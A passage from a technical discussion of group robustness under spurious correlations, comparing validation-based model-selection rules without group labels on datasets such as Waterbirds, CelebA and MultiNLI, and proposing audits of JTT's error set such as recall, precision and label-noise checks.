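Worst-class accuracy is clearly better than overall accuracy on average, but much of its advantage probably comes from class imbalance. Of the six datasets, Yang and colleagues list only MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, as having a spurious correlation and no other kind of imbalance. The two rules perform almost equally well on it.

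CelebA illustrates the weakness. Men make up about 6% of the blond faces in the training set. If the validation set is similar, improving accuracy on blond men from 47% to 89% raises accuracy on the blond class by only 2.4 points, and a loss of 2.5 points on blond women would cancel that gain.

Selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy fails if the correlation is equally strong in both classes. Suppose the background matches the label for 95% of the examples in each class, in both the training and validation sets. A model that uses only the background then has 95% accuracy on both classes and 0% on the minority groups. A model that ignores the background and is right 90% of the time in every group has a lower worst-class accuracy, so selecting by worst-class accuracy gives the wrong model. The difference between class accuracies is zero for both models, so it can't distinguish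 them either.

Li and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, proposed that second measure as a stopping rule. They showed that a small difference between classes is necessary for a small difference between groups, but the example above shows that it is not sufficient.

Later results with these rules are good, though the datasets suit them. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) refits the last layer with more weight on uncertain examples and chooses settings by worst-class accuracy. This method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for last-layer retraining with group labels. The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for the rule because half of the waterbirds in that validation set are on land, so worst-class accuracy already reflects the minority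 group. In the same paper, the method of Li and colleagues has almost identical results with and without validation group labels on MultiNLI (71.2% and 70.8%) and CivilComments (79.3% for both).

JTT did not do well without group labels. In the *Change is Hard* benchmark, with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, it reached 48.3% on CelebA and 51.0% on CivilComments, while ERM reached 57.6% and 63.2%. Averaged over 12 datasets, JTT reached 60.1% and ERM 59.9%.

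Another substitute for the missing group labels is a biased model's predictions. Tsirigotis and colleagues divide the validation set by true label and by the biased model's prediction, then compute the new model's accuracy in each part. With two classes, this gives four accuracies, and the score is either their average or their minimum. Using this score, uLA reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels.

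The score depends on the same assumption as JTT, because two of its four parts are the biased model's errors. If those errors are mostly hard or mislabelled examples, a high score is not evidence that the minority group has improved. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that the score was less reliable when the biased model came from ordinary training, since such a model may fit the training set completely. The score's correlation with balanced test accuracy was 0.69 with that model and 0.82 with a simple classifier on features learned without labels. Garg and colleagues tune their method by worst-group accuracy over the groups it has discovered, so a group it misses does not affect the tuning.

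### Checks on the error set

Since no substitute is fully reliable, it is worth annotating a small sample and examining the error set directly. The next table shows the two basic measurements for a working error set and for three kinds of failure. The last row is the earlier calculation for symmetric label noise.

| Case | Share of training set in the error set | Precision for the worst group | Recall for the worst group |
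|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT's first model | 5% | 19% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, first model trained to convergence | about 0% | undefined | about 0% |
| MultiNLI, many hard examples | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| Waterbirds, 10% wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 88% of the correctly labelled members |

Low recall, meaning that the first model misclassifies few of the minority examples, indicates that it has already fitted the minority. Recall has to be measured on training examples, because a network that has memorized them can still make many mistakes on the validation set. Class labels are already available, so someone who suspects a problem with waterbirds on land needs to annotate backgrounds only for the waterbirds.

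JTT's error set contains about 185 waterbirds, and checking all their backgrounds would find the 49 on land. A random 300 of the 928 waterbirds outside the set would include about two on land, which suggests that the set missed about six. With so few found, the recall estimate is rough, between 70% and 98%. But if the first model had fitted 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a sample of the same size would include about 14, so success and failure are easy to tell apart.

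Low precision is harder to interpret, since JTT works on CelebA with 9% precision. It is more useful to calculate how strongly the attribute predicts the label before and after upweighting, which requires annotating some landbirds too. If upweighting hasn't weakened that correlation, the extra weight has gone to the wrong examples.

Hard examples and wrong labels both lower precision, and telling them apart requires looking at the examples. Suppose an audit of 100 pictures from the 685-picture error set in the last row of the table finds 66 wrong labels. The whole set then has about 450 wrong labels, or 9% of the training data, and any upweight factor above about ten would give the wrong labels in the largest group more weight than the right ones. If an audit of 100 pictures from the clean 257-picture set found no wrong labels, that set would probably contain fewer than eight, and a factor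 of 100 would be safe.

An audit of the error set misses wrong labels that agree with the shortcut, because those examples never enter the set. Checking a few dozen examples outside the set would help find them. All the labels in the smallest validation group are worth checking, because that group determines which settings are chosen.

**Stability across training lengths.** Saving the first model after every epoch gives an error set for each epoch from a single training run. If the set is shrinking quickly at the chosen epoch, the model is probably memorizing the minority. If most examples in the set contradict one attribute at one epoch and a different attribute at the next, there is probably more than one shortcut, as on UrbanCars.

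Repeating the run with other random seeds shows whether the mix of groups in the error set is stable. Which examples from each group appear matters less, because swapping them for others from the same group barely changed JTT's accuracy. High overlap between the runs' error sets isn't reassuring, because mislabelled examples are likely to appear in all of them.

**Accuracy on each suspected attribute, before and after.** This check shows whether a method has corrected one shortcut but strengthened the effect of another. It compares the accuracy of ERM and the final model on examples where only one attribute misleads, and repeats this for every attribute that might be spurious, including those the method does not target. Accuracy is a better measure than the gap to in-distribution accuracy, because that gap also narrows when the model gets worse on ordinary examples. With 50 examples per attribute,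 a ten-point drop is a difference of five examples and could be chance, so a few hundred are better.

The same comparison should include a model trained with balanced classes. If JTT does no better than that model on the minority group, its error set probably did little more than correct the class imbalance.
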